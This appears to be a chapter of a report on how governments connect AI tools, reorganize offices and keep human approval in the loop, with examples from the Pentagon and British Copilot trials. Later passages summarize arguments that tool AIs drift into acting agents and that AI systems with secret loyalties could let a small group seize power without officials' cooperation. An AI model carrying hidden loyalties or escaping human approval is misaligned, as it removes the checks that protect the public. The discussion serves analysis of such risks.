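Bowen's tactics for getting past clearance points also work for bad projects. If an office judges each request afresh, asking twice has the same effect as having two reviewers, either of whom can approve the proposal. In the earlier example, a third request raises the share of bad proposals passed from 51 percent to 66 percent. With AI tools, rewriting a rejected proposal takes almost no effort, so supporters can keep asking until a tired reviewer agrees. An office can protect itself by recording what it refused and why, and by requiring anyone who asks again to explain what has changed.

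## Connecting tools and data that were built apart

Even if the transport and agriculture ministries agree to open their records to a tool that could detect emergency grain heading for a closed port, someone still has to connect two databases that were not designed to work together. *Interface cost* is the work of making one system's output usable by another system or office.

### What has to match

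The tool first has to recognize that both databases refer to the same port. If one uses a customs code and the other uses the town's name, a simple search finds no match. The ministries also need compatible definitions. "Closed" might mean closed to all ships in one database and only to ferries in the other. One database might count grain as "arrived" when the ship docks, and the other when the last truck leaves.

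Passing on a number without its uncertainty can reverse a decision. Suppose a harvest tool forecasts 10 million tonnes of grain, with a standard deviation of 2 million, and the country needs 9.5 million. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance of a shortfall is 40 percent. An import tool that receives only the 10 million figure will plan for a small surplus.

Passing probabilities between tools can also cause errors if the tools use different time periods. If a bridge tool gives a 2 percent chance of failure per year, and a budgeting tool treats this as the chance over 30 years, the budget will be badly wrong, because the 30-year chance is about 45 percent. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 after one program supplied thruster data in pound-force seconds to another that was written for newton-seconds. The navigators therefore underestimated the thrusters' effect by a factor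 of 4.45, although the numbers did not look uncertain.

The receiving office also needs a record of where each claim came from. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a ship carries weapons, and a positive report is nine times as likely if the ship carries weapons as if it doesn't. One positive report raises the chance to 50 percent, and a second, independent one raises it to 90 percent. But if the reports came from two agencies' tools that relied on the same satellite photograph, the chance stays at 50 percent after the second report.

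The tool also needs permission to read both databases, which the law may not allow, and a security office usually has to approve the software before it can run on a government network. In the US military this approval can take up to 18 months, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*, an article about the Pentagon's chief AI officer. Officials are trying to speed it up.

### Forty-five interfaces or ten

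An agency that connects every pair of its n tools directly needs n(n − 1)/2 interfaces. It can instead connect each tool to a shared hub, which takes only n interfaces.

| Tools | Interfaces if joined pairwise | Interfaces with a hub |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 45 | 10 |
| 11 | 55 | 11 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 100 |

The pairwise figure is a maximum, because many pairs of tools have no data to exchange. If each of 10 tools shares data with only two others, 10 interfaces are enough, which is as many as a hub would need.

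A hub also has drawbacks. Every tool has to describe its data in the hub's vocabulary. If the hub can only record a port as "open" or "closed", the transport ministry can't report that the port is open to ships under 150 metres, which someone planning a grain shipment needs to know. The company that supplies the hub also gains bargaining power, since a government that wants to stop using the hub has to rebuild every interface.

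Failures are rarer with a hub than with many separate interfaces, but they affect everyone. Suppose each of 45 separate interfaces is down 1 percent of the time, independently of the others. At least one will be down 36 percent of the time, but the rest will nearly always be working. If a hub is down 1 percent of the time, all exchange between tools stops for a total of nearly four days a year. A wrong entry in a hub can also mislead every user, but a correction reaches every user too, unlike the analyst's 2019 note about the school at Minab.

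### Systems that copy organizations

Governments rarely choose an arrangement from scratch, because their agencies have already bought systems separately. The American computer scientist Melvin Conway argued in *How Do Committees Invent?* (1968) that such separation is almost inevitable, because organizations are bound to design systems whose structure copies their own lines of communication.

He reasoned that if two parts of a system exchange data, the groups that designed them must have agreed on an interface, and so must have communicated. If the parts exchange nothing, their designers had nothing to negotiate. So when each part has its own design group, a diagram of the system looks the same as a diagram of which groups communicated. In one of his examples, an organization assigned five people to write one compiler (a program that translates programming code for a computer) and three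 to write another. The first compiler ran in five phases and the second in three. In another example, two military services had orders to develop a common weapon system, and after great effort "they produced a copy of their organization chart".

Conway later recalled that the *Harvard Business Review* rejected the article because it didn't prove its thesis. The objection was reasonable, because the argument doesn't show whether the groups or the design came first. Managers may set up their groups to fit a design they have already chosen. Conway admitted in a footnote that the claim might be trivial, depending on what counts as negotiation.

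*Exploring the Duality between Product and Organizational Architectures* (MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak, 2012) provides better evidence. It compares pairs of software products that did the same job, one built by a close-knit team at a company and the other by a scattered open-source community. The researchers used the code to map which parts depended on which, and measured how far a change in one part could spread. In every pair the open-source product was more modular, meaning that its parts depended less on one another, by up to a factor of eight. This fits Conway's thesis, but scattered volunteers may only be able to work on software that is already modular, in which case the design shaped the organization.

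Other studies add qualifications. *Beyond the "Mirroring" Hypothesis* examined 100 components at three air-conditioning firms. The firms shared less information with the suppliers of loosely connected components, as Conway would expect, but only when the components' design was stable. *In Search of Socio-Technical Congruence* (2021), a large study that followed software projects over time, suggests that obeying Conway's law makes no observable difference to a project.

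Conway's thesis is therefore a reasonable guess about what separate agencies will build, but it doesn't establish that the result will work badly. Separate systems also have an advantage because an agency can replace its own tool without disturbing anyone else's. When agencies do need to share data, they can follow Conway's advice to organize designers according to who needs to communicate. The US Army did something similar in October 2025. According to GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026), it regrouped many of the offices responsible for its battlefield network to match the four layers of the planned network, with a manager for each.

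### Connecting the American armed services

Since 2019 the Pentagon has been trying to connect the command systems of all its services, and later those of its allies, through an effort called Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2). GAO's April 2025 audit, *Defense Command and Control*, describes how analysts in a typical operations centre read data from several systems on several screens and type it into yet another system. The military calls this "swivel chair" analysis. A full picture of a contested battlefield would require linking hundreds of critical systems.

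Progress has been slow. In January 2023 GAO found that the Pentagon hadn't decided which existing systems would take part and that the Air Force had delivered no new capability, according to USNI News' *GAO Report on Emerging Pentagon Battle Management Programs* (2023). By 2025 the Pentagon had agreed on 12 functions that the connected systems should perform, but it still had no framework for guiding investment or measuring progress. A senior Air Force official told GAO that people now largely consider the original goal of connecting "every sensor" to "every shooter" unrealistic and unhelpful. Joining even 300 systems pairwise could take 44,850 interfaces, which supports the official's view.

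Meanwhile, the Army, Navy and Air Force each ran their own project, and GAO listed separate data projects at eight of the 11 combatant commands, which direct operations. This seems to fit Conway's thesis, but GAO also found more specific obstacles. Some suppliers use proprietary connections that restrict what the government can attach to their software. Intelligence agencies follow different data standards from the military. Officials called overly restrictive secrecy classifications a serious hindrance and knew of no office working on a solution.

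Sharing data among allies can also require an agreement between each pair of countries. The United States may have data-sharing agreements with both Australia and Japan, but officials said it can't put the two countries on the same network unless they also have an agreement with each other. Ten countries could therefore need 45 agreements, unless they all sign the same one.

Some connections have worked. Military planners at Central Command used to collect information separately from operations and logistics staff, then combine it in documents and slides to check whether a plan was feasible. After an experiment linked the operations and logistics systems, planners could see supply problems immediately and adjust the plan. GAO criticized the military for not sharing such lessons widely enough and made three recommendations. It still listed all three as open in July 2026, which means it hadn't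 confirmed any action on them, though some work may have gone unreported.

More recent audits found similar trouble. The Army's new network gives all applications a common source of data, and the Army wants it in 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032. In August 2026, GAO reported that the Army had neither a detailed schedule nor a lifetime cost estimate for the network. Equipping one division will cost more than $1 billion, according to MeriTalk's *GAO: Army Lacks Cost, Schedule Detail for Battlefield Network Modernization*. Army testers reported progress in early 2026 but still planned to work on translating data between parts of the network.

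Even a well-designed interface fails if one side is delivered late. The Vanguard USA's *GAO finds Pentagon GPS backup efforts fragmented* describes an October 2026 audit of a more secure military GPS signal. Bombs and missiles will probably get the new signal before the aircraft and ships that launch them. Since the launcher usually passes its position to the weapon, the mismatch could cause problems before and after launch. A council oversees these programmes and can recommend budgets, but each service controls its own money.

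### Maven as a hub

Maven, the targeting platform, has grown much faster. It had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to a Pentagon official (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data (Croxton 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). In October the Marine Corps opened it to all of its commands (Terrill 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Previously only certain units could use it, and only on one secret network. The Marines also now file their situation reports through a Maven application instead of a manual process.

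Maven is part of the CJADC2 effort, and most of this growth came after GAO's 2025 audit, so comparing the two doesn't test one approach against another. Still, Maven's main software supplier, Palantir, builds its connections, while under CJADC2 dozens of organizations are supposed to connect to one another. Going by Conway's argument, Palantir's job should be easier. The war with Iran also gave commands an urgent reason to sign up for Maven.

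The number of users doesn't show how much they use the platform or whether their decisions improve. "Six, eight, ten" is an offhand estimate and is small compared with the hundreds of systems that GAO says need linking. Marines can get accounts only on networks they already have permission to use, so Maven hasn't removed the barriers between levels of secrecy. Supply data also remains a weak point. At the conference Harper covered, Stanley said the Pentagon is "not good at" connecting its supply records to the early stages of production, which it would need to do to plan for a war lasting months.

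Officials from several organizations told GAO that the military could become locked into certain companies, after they saw how heavily its experiments relied on one contractor's AI software, which GAO didn't name. Since then the Pentagon has raised the ceiling on Maven's contract to more than $1 billion and ordered that Maven become a formal, long-term programme. Both steps make it harder to switch suppliers. The Army hired Anduril and Lockheed Martin to develop rival software for its new network. This preserves a choice of supplier, but the Army now has to ensure that divisions with different software can still use the same data.

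### Language models as translators

Language models could make part of this work easier. A model can infer that a column labelled "prt_cd" in a badly documented database contains port codes, then write a program that converts the data into another ministry's format. But engineers have translated formats for years without such models. *Army Breaks "New" Ground Connecting Weapons Systems For War* (Osborn, 2026) describes small military gateways that do this with network routers and similar equipment. The article is enthusiastic, and it is not very careful, since it gives the time from detecting a target to attacking it as milliseconds in one place and seconds in another.

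Direct tests of language models as translators between government systems are hard to find, and the closest evidence is about their general reliability. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that AI agents do well at software because a program can test their work and errors show up quickly. On other tasks, agents can invent answers, respond differently to small changes in wording, and misstate how confident they are.

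Terrill reports that Maven processes about 6 million pages of text a day. If a model misread one page in 1,000, it would misread 6,000 pages a day. It therefore seems safer to have a model write a conversion program, which engineers can test before anyone relies on it, than to have it interpret every message as it arrives.

A conversion program can pass its tests and still change what the data means. Engineers can convert 1,000 records into the new format and back, then check that nothing has changed, which would catch a lost digit. But if the program turns "docked" into "arrived" and back into "docked", the records will match even though the agriculture ministry counts grain as arrived only after unloading. A model could search both ministries' manuals for such differences, perhaps more thoroughly than a committee would, but officials would still have to choose a definition, as they did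 for enemy soldiers in Vietnam.

A model also can't grant itself permission to read a file. To translate between a secret network and an open one, it needs approval for both, and because it has to read secret material, it could leak some to the open network. Reid and colleagues warn that interactions between agents from different organizations can cause failures that no single organization's controls can reach. If the transport ministry's agent misunderstands the agriculture ministry's, each ministry might inspect its own system and find nothing wrong.

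Suppose connecting two tools takes 100 working days: 40 to write and test the conversion, 20 to agree on definitions, and 40 to get access and security approval. If a language model made the conversion ten times faster, the total would fall to 64 days. Agreement and approval would take 60 of those, so an even better model could save at most four more days.

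## How agencies can enlarge their capacity, and what it costs

Reorganizing the offices might save time where better software can't save much more. Jay Galbraith set out the options in 1974. He defined uncertainty as the gap between the information a task requires and the information the organization already has. The wider the gap, the more information people have to exchange while they work.

Organizations first try to manage by setting rules and targets and referring unusual cases to superiors, who become overloaded when there are too many. Galbraith argued that an organization can then reduce the information it needs by accepting slack, such as later deadlines or larger reserves, or by giving one unit everything required to handle a whole problem. It can also process more information by investing in vertical information systems, which carry information up to decision-makers, or by creating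 lateral relations, which let people in different offices settle matters among themselves. He warned that an organization that chooses none of these will get slack anyway, because its work will arrive late or get worse. NIST's vulnerability database, for example, fell behind for two years before the institute officially narrowed its job.

In *Information Processing as an Integrating Concept in Organizational Design*, Tushman and Nadler (1978) built a broader theory on the idea that an organization works best when its capacity to process information matches what its work requires. They called this match *congruence*, though later writers usually call it *fit*. Too little capacity leads to delays and poor decisions, while too much wastes money and time on unneeded staff, systems and meetings.

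An agency can have enough capacity at one step and too little at the next. In the hypothetical agency, analysts have time to spend 48 minutes checking each recommendation, but the committee above them can decide on only one in a hundred.

Galbraith's definition also assumes that the missing information exists somewhere. *Organizational Information Requirements, Media Richness and Structural Design* (Daft and Lengel, 1986) distinguishes uncertainty from *equivocality*, where people interpret the same situation in conflicting ways. More data would not have settled Milwaukee's dispute over what a playground is for. Managers settle such questions by talking until they share an interpretation.

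### Accepting delay and dividing the work

Slack can remove the need for information. If the agriculture ministry stores an extra month's supply of grain, it doesn't need an early warning that a port will close. It pays for the storage, but it no longer depends on two databases having consistent records on the port.

Delay is another form of slack, but it costs the public little only while the committee has time to spare. Suppose that each undecided matter costs the public $1,000 a day. By the earlier formula, 9 matters are in the system on average when 9 arrive each day, and 99 when 9.9 arrive. The extra 0.9 matters a day therefore cost $90,000 a day, or $100,000 each. About $10,000 of that comes from the extra matter's own wait, and the rest from the longer waits it causes for others. An agency this close to its limit should refuse matters worth less than $100,000, even if they seem worth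 deciding on their own.

Self-contained units reduce the need to coordinate. The agency could divide itself into five regional units, each with its own analysts and a panel that decides 10 matters a day. If the panels are as good as the old committee, the agency can now decide 50 a day. Traditionally, the five units would need five of every specialist, or have to do without some. AI tools reduce this problem, because copying a forecasting tool for each region is often much cheaper than hiring five forecasters.

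Separate units can't easily share their load, though. If two panels each receive 9 matters a day, the average delay is 1 day. If they took matters from a common queue, the delay would average a little over half a day, because neither panel would sit idle while the other had work waiting. Separate panels may also treat similar cases differently. Any way of dividing the work will also split some problem between units. A food-supply unit that controlled the port as well as the grain would handle the closure well, but it would have to negotiate with everyone who ships anything else.

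### Machines that sort and summarize

Most plans for AI in government propose vertical information systems in Galbraith's sense. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) describes two ways these systems can ease overload. Triage sorts incoming cases so that managers don't have to screen everything, and compression turns long material into short summaries. If better files let the committee decide each matter in half the time, its capacity would rise from 10 matters a day to 20.

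The British government tested how much time such help saves by giving 20,000 employees in 12 organizations Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into office software, for the last three months of 2024. The Government Digital Service reported in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) that employees saved an average of 26 minutes a day, which would come to 13 working days a year.

Users estimated these savings themselves by choosing from ranges such as "more than an hour", and the analysts took the middle of each range. Seventeen percent of users noticed no clear saving. Only 7,115 people answered the survey, and if the other licence holders saved nothing, the average across all 20,000 licences would be about 9 minutes. That is too pessimistic, since about 80 percent of licence holders were using the tool, but people who liked it may have been more likely to respond. Policy staff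 found the tool weak on nuance and conflicting sources, and that kind of material tends to reach senior committees.

The Department for Business and Trade, one of the participating departments, studied the tool more closely and found less benefit. For *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), it asked 1,000 licence holders to keep a diary of their tasks for a week, and 32 percent did. It also watched six users and five non-users do the same kinds of task and scored their work out of five.

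| Observed task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4 |
| Making slides | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Eleven people are far too few to support a firm conclusion, and the users may already have been worse at Excel. The large gain on summaries is still encouraging for an agency that wants to shorten what its leaders read.

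The diaries show that an assistant can also create work. People sometimes discarded what Copilot produced, or did a task only because they had Copilot. The department counted the time spent on both as a loss, which cut the average saving for data analysis from 2 hours per task to 0.6. The adjustment is harsh, because an analysis that nobody would otherwise have attempted may be worth having. But the diaries don't record the time someone must spend reading it.

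The evaluation found no robust evidence that the saved time raised productivity, and colleagues without Copilot hadn't noticed any improvement. The department adds that productivity wasn't a key aim and that it collected little data on productivity. Some people used the time for strategic work and others for training or a lunchtime walk.

A later evaluation, the Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), compared survey responses from users and non-users in a six-month trial with 3,549 staff, and adjusted statistically for differences between the groups. It found that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day, according to Markson's *Copilot trial* (2026). The participants worked in central offices, so the result doesn't extend to staff who deal with benefit claimants. Technology Record's *UK government trial finds Microsoft 365 Copilot boosts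 job satisfaction* lists other limits: the department didn't assign licences at random, relied on self-reports, and had no measurements from before the trial.

A large experiment in companies avoided most of these problems. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) gave randomly chosen workers at 66 firms an assistant of this kind and tracked what they did. Those who used it spent two fewer hours a week on email. The researchers detected no change in the amount or kind of other work people did. Workers can answer email faster without anyone's agreement, but changing who attends a meeting or approves a file requires other people to change too.

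If the committee's members saved 26 minutes of every eight-hour day and spent all of it on decisions, they could decide about 10.6 matters a day instead of 10. With 9.9 arriving each day, the average delay would fall from 10 days to about a day and a half. A 5 percent saving helps this much because the committee could already almost keep up, and it would hardly help one facing 1,000 recommendations a day. All these trials used assistants from 2024 or early 2025, and newer models may save more.

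### Helping people decide, or helping them report

An agency also has to choose whose work its tools support. In *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*, Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2014) studied manufacturers in America and Europe. They theorized that technology that makes knowledge easier to get lets junior people solve more problems themselves, while technology that makes communication easier encourages them to ask a superior. Consistent with this, plant managers had more autonomy where they had software that brought together information about the plant, and both workers and plant managers had less autonomy where internal networks improved communication.

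AI can help local staff make decisions or help headquarters make them. For example, a model could answer a bridge inspector's question on site so that the inspector can decide, or the same model could summarize every inspector's report so that headquarters can. An agency with a bottleneck at the top should prefer to use AI to help local staff. If they settled enough cases to cut referrals from 9 a day to 5, the committee's average delay would fall from 1 day to 0.2. Making reports easier to send would increase referrals and lengthen the delay.

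*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) adds AI to Garicano's model, in which workers pass hard problems up to specialists. If the AI is basic and can work alone, it takes over routine work, and people move towards solving the problems it can't. If it is more advanced, it becomes the specialist, and people do the routine work and ask it for help. A superhuman tool would therefore sit above officials in the model's knowledge hierarchy, even though they still have authority over it.

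They also compare AI that can work alone with AI that can only assist. AI that only assists mostly benefits the least knowledgeable people, but total output is higher when AI may work alone. In their model, a government that keeps people in charge of every task therefore gives up some output. The model assigns work by knowledge and leaves out law, consent and responsibility, so it can't settle whether a government should accept that loss.

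### Joint cells

Lateral relations move a decision to the people who have the information. Galbraith listed several forms, from direct contact between two managers, through liaison officers, temporary task forces and permanent teams, to a matrix in which staff answer to two bosses. The more elaborate forms take more of people's time.

A joint cell for the grain problem might have one person from each ministry, a tool that can read both ministries' records, and the authority to divert a ship or delay the repairs. The authority matters most, because without it the cell can only make recommendations to others.

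The invented agency could move 30 of its 100 analysts into five cells of six. If each cell decided 10 matters a day, the agency would gain 50 decisions a day, but the remaining 70 analysts would have about 34 minutes to check each recommendation, down from 48. The cells would also face the kind of disagreement about meaning that Daft and Lengel describe, for example over when grain counts as having arrived.

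### Approval in advance

Agencies gain the most capacity by going back to rules. A committee can approve a class of actions once, and staff or tools can then carry out every case within it. This is *management by exception* with the exceptions defined beforehand. AI models extend this method to rules too imprecise for ordinary software, such as "inspect any bridge with more corrosion than its age would explain".

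Suppose the committee spends one day approving ten such rules, each covering 50 recommendations a day. From then on, 500 recommendations a day can go ahead without a separate decision, fifty times the old rate, provided the agency has the inspectors to carry them out.

A bad rule also repeats its mistake. If a rule is wrong for a tenth of its cases and each mistake wastes $20,000, the rule costs $100,000 a day, or $2 million if nobody notices for 20 working days. Checking a random 10 of its cases a day would give analysts a 96 percent chance of finding at least one mistake within three days, assuming they can recognize one. The agency can also give each rule an expiry date, so that somebody has to review it.

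American environmental law has worked this way for decades. Federal agencies define "categorical exclusions", classes of action that normally have no significant effect and so need no detailed environmental study except in extraordinary circumstances. This spares agencies from writing studies of routine work such as repainting offices. In 2014, GAO cited an estimate that about 95 percent of environmental reviews were categorical exclusions.

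But the excluded class can be too wide. In 2009 the office that regulated offshore drilling used an exclusion for BP's exploration plan at the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. The well blew out in April 2010, killing 11 workers and causing an enormous oil spill. A full study might not have prevented the blowout, which had a lot to do with decisions during drilling, but officials would have had to consider what a large spill could do.

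Limits on an approval seem to work better when software enforces them than when they are only written as instructions. In *RELIC*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested new teams of AI coding agents with and without the rules that earlier agents had developed for working together. Their software behaved correctly in 25.4 percent of tests without the rules, 34.6 percent with the rules as text, and 41.2 percent when the system also enforced them. These were programming exercises, and most tests still failed. For an agency, the equivalent would be a payment system that can't release more than the approved sum, whatever the AI tool recommends.

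Some limits are hard to write down, so an AI agent also has to recognize when to refer a case to a person. *Harder Than the Task* (2026) treats this as an organizational skill. The agency already has rules, delegated powers and ways to escalate a problem, and the AI agent has to recognize which of them applies.

### When a tool starts to decide

These arrangements shade into one another, and a useful way to tell them apart is to ask what happens if the official does nothing.

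| Arrangement | If the official does nothing |
|---|---|
| The tool ranks the options | No action |
| The tool proposes one action, with reasons | No action |
| The tool acts unless an official objects within an hour | The action goes ahead |
| The tool acts within a narrow class approved in advance | Actions in that class go ahead |
| The tool pursues a goal and chooses its own actions | Actions go ahead that nobody considered |

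In the first two rows, the official formally makes every decision. *Behavioural feasible set* argues that decision support turns into "delegated judgement" when systems routinely deliver proposals that suit a manager's schedule and come with plausible reasons. The official still signs, but the tool has already excluded some options. A sorting tool that sends the committee 10 of a day's 1,000 recommendations has in effect rejected the other 990.

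In the third row, the right to object may be of very little use. If a tool starts 500 actions a day, an official who does nothing else has 58 seconds to consider each one.

Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, distinguishes systems that execute a policy from agents, which generate their own. This distinction separates the last two rows. When a system executes a policy, a person has fixed beforehand what it does in each situation. An agent receives a goal, works out a course of action that didn't exist before, and decides when to act. A tool that orders an inspection whenever a crack exceeds 2 millimetres is executing the committee's decision, whereas a system told to keep the region's bridges safe within a budget makes its own decisions and is no longer a *superhuman tool* as defined here. In Foster's account, supervising such a system is less about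 giving commands than about deciding where people should direct their attention.

An agency can cross this line without meaning to. Suppose the committee approves inspections for every bridge that the tool gives a risk score above 70. When a supplier updates the tool, the same rule covers different bridges, and nobody has voted on the change. An approval of that kind should lapse whenever the tool is updated.

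### The pressure to stop waiting for people

The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that advisory systems will tend to lose out to systems that act. His economic reason is that people are slow and expensive, so a firm or state that waits for a person to approve each step falls behind one that doesn't. His technical reason is that a system that acts should also become more intelligent, because it can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and where to spend its computing power, and then learn from the results. A bridge tool that orders its own inspections can send inspectors where its estimates are least certain, while an advisory tool learns only from the inspections that officials approve. So even people who start with advisory tools have a constant incentive to let them act.

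The economic argument for removing approval is strongest where approval takes up much of the total time. Removing a 2-day approval from a 200-day bridge repair saves 1 percent of the time, while removing a 2-minute approval from a missile crew's 3-minute window saves two thirds. This fits Drexler's view that control will shift to machines much more in fast tactical work than in strategy.

The technical part allows a compromise. The committee could approve 20 exploratory inspections a day and let the tool choose which bridges to inspect. The tool would then learn from its own choices, but only through inspections, which are cheap and do little harm. Drexler likewise separates developing an AI system, which may involve much trial and error, from the bounded service that people then use.

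Acting quickly is also no advantage when the action is wrong. In August 2012, faulty trading software at the American firm Knight Capital lost about $440 million in roughly 45 minutes, and the firm had to find rescuers within days. A ministry of transport has no competitor to take its customers, so it is under less pressure to automate, but it also faces no comparable market pressure to stop a bad system.

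Gwern's argument is therefore persuasive as a prediction about incentives, particularly for armed forces, but weaker as a claim that every office must yield to those incentives. In civilian agencies, the pressure is more likely to come from a backlog than from a foreign rival. An official with 500 files waiting can easily see the appeal of letting the tool finish them.

### Officials who can no longer refuse

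Waiting for people slows an agency down, but it also makes it harder for a leader to abuse power. A leader who wants to do something illegal usually needs many others to help, and they can refuse, delay or tell the public. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could remove this check. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers and officials, a small group could seize or keep power without persuading many people to cooperate. Davidson and his colleagues are particularly worried about systems built to be loyal to one leader, systems with secret loyalties, and a few people having exclusive access to the most capable AI.

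Tax officials once provided a check of this kind. In September 1972 the White House counsel, John Dean, gave the head of the IRS, Johnnie Walters, a list of Democrats whom the White House wanted investigated. Walters consulted the Treasury Secretary, George Shultz, who told him to do nothing. Walters then locked the list in a safe. A system that selected and opened tax investigations on the White House's instructions would not have needed the consent of either man.

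A refusal doesn't always stop an order. In October 1973 President Nixon told his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned rather than comply, and his deputy also refused, but the next official in line fired the prosecutor. The refusals had made the order a public scandal, however, and a new prosecutor was appointed within two weeks.

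The number of people involved therefore matters as well as their rank. If an unlawful order has to pass through 20 officials, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses is 88 percent. With two officials it is 19 percent. Real officials don't decide independently, since they may all fear the same leader, or one refusal may embolden the rest.

*Beyond Information-Processing Capacity* proposes that moving work from people to machines has large consequences for an organization when it changes who depends on whom. A tool that drafts letters changes little, because the minister still depends on staff to send payments and open investigations. Software that takes over those final steps changes much more, even if it is simple. Galbraith's strategies also differ in how much they reduce the dependence on staff. Slack and joint cells keep people in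 the work, while advance approval removes them from each case it covers. A later leader can also widen the class of cases approved in advance, even if an earlier one kept it narrow.

Officials can also misuse their power to refuse. Many school officials in the American South resisted desegregation for years after the Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools in 1954. An elected government can fairly complain when its staff block lawful policies, and machines that reliably carried out those policies would strengthen democratic control. But an agency that can no longer obstruct lawful orders may be unable to obstruct unlawful ones either.

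Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI systems to refuse to help with illegal seizures of power, and want outsiders to audit the systems for hidden loyalties. A machine's refusal could replace an official's only if the leader can't rewrite the machine's instructions. Governments may not welcome such refusals, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed, because a tool that can refuse an unlawful order might also refuse a lawful one during an operation. An agency can avoid relying wholly on either machines or officials to refuse by automating the analysis but still requiring several people to approve the few actions that could be used against opponents, such as arrests, tax investigations and the use of force.

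## Whether these limits cap what the tools achieve

Requiring several people to approve an arrest or an air strike keeps part of the process at human speed, however fast the tools become. Gene Amdahl, an American computer designer, made a similar point in 1967 about machines with many processors. Extra processors can't speed up the parts of a program that have to run one after another, and once everything else is fast, those parts take up most of the running time. Engineers now write his argument as a formula:

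speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s),

where p is the share of the original time that an improvement affects, and s is how many times faster that share becomes.

Suppose an agency takes 100 days to prepare a bridge repair, 90 for analysis and 10 for approvals. Tools that make the analysis 1,000 times faster cut the total to 10.09 days, so the process becomes 9.9 times faster. If analysis took only 60 of the 100 days, the same tools would make the process only 2.5 times faster.

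In the first case, even infinitely fast tools can't make the process more than 10 times faster as long as approvals take 10 days. If the agency cuts approvals to 5 days, the total falls to 5.09 days and the speed-up rises to 19.6. This reform halves the total once the tools are in place. Before they arrived, it would have saved 5 days out of 100, and few officials would have fought for it.

Design took very little of the time needed to develop the first Covid-19 vaccines. Moderna and American government scientists settled the design of their vaccine in January 2020, within days of seeing the virus's genome, and the US government authorized it on 18 December. A tool that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved only a few days out of eleven months. Yet eleven months was extraordinarily fast for a vaccine. Much of the time was saved because companies overlapped stages of testing that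 they usually run in turn, and governments paid for doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked.

Amdahl's formula also measures only the time to finish a fixed piece of work. In 1988 John Gustafson, a computer scientist at Sandia National Laboratories, objected that people with a bigger computer usually give it a bigger problem. His team enlarged three problems to suit a machine with 1,024 processors and achieved speed-ups of more than 1,000-fold. An agency could likewise still take 100 days but use the 90 days of analysis to compare 1,000 times as many repair plans. It might choose a much better plan, but the formula would show no gain.

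### The scarcest input

Economists make a version of this argument about output instead of time. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives the example of computers that do matrix calculations extremely fast while people still decide which calculations to do. He calls such human tasks "weak links" because a shortage of any one of them limits total output.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, work out how much it holds back. The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for less of another. If σ is zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share a of all spending, and σ is below 1, total output is multiplied by

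(1 / (1 − a))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

When σ is 0.5, this equals 1/(1 − a), which is also the limit in Amdahl's formula. Other values give very different results.

| σ | Output if machines perfect a third of the work | Output if machines perfect 90 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.14 times | 2.2 times |
| 0.3 | 1.19 times | 2.7 times |
| 0.5 | 1.5 times | 10 times |
| 0.75 | 3.4 times | 1,000 times |
| 1 or more | no limit | no limit |

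Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.3. At that value, infinite productivity in half of all paid work, or about a third of the economy, would raise output by only about 19 percent (their draft, marked preliminary, gives 18). Nobody has measured σ for a government's work, so the formula can't give an agency's ceiling. It mainly shows that a ceiling can be surprisingly low if tools and officials are poor substitutes for each other.

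The historical half of the paper is evidence that such limits can change. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87 percent of their productivity growth up to 2023. Most of the growth came from using machines for new tasks rather than from better machines for old ones. The estimate is rough, partly because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated and when, a step they call "heroic". It is also sensitive to σ, and the loss falls to 57 percent when σ is 0.1.

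They also project the model forward. If people always have to do 5 percent of the tasks, perfecting the rest eventually multiplies output by about 3.6. Even this isn't strictly a fixed ceiling, because output then keeps rising slowly as people get better at their remaining tasks. If machines eventually take over every task, growth explodes. At the historical pace of automation, the two scenarios would look the same for about 75 years. At the pace of the computer industry, the explosion comes around 2060.

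With a tool portfolio, people keep some tasks by definition, however capable the technology is. But the government can reduce the work each decision takes, for example by approving actions in advance.

The blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) disputes these projections. It forecasts economic growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, against 13 percent in Jones's fastest scenario, mainly because it predicts earlier automation. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the disagreement between the two camps to how seriously they take weak links. Past growth alone cannot show how much weak links will matter, because no earlier technology threatened to take over nearly every task.

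### From written code to released software

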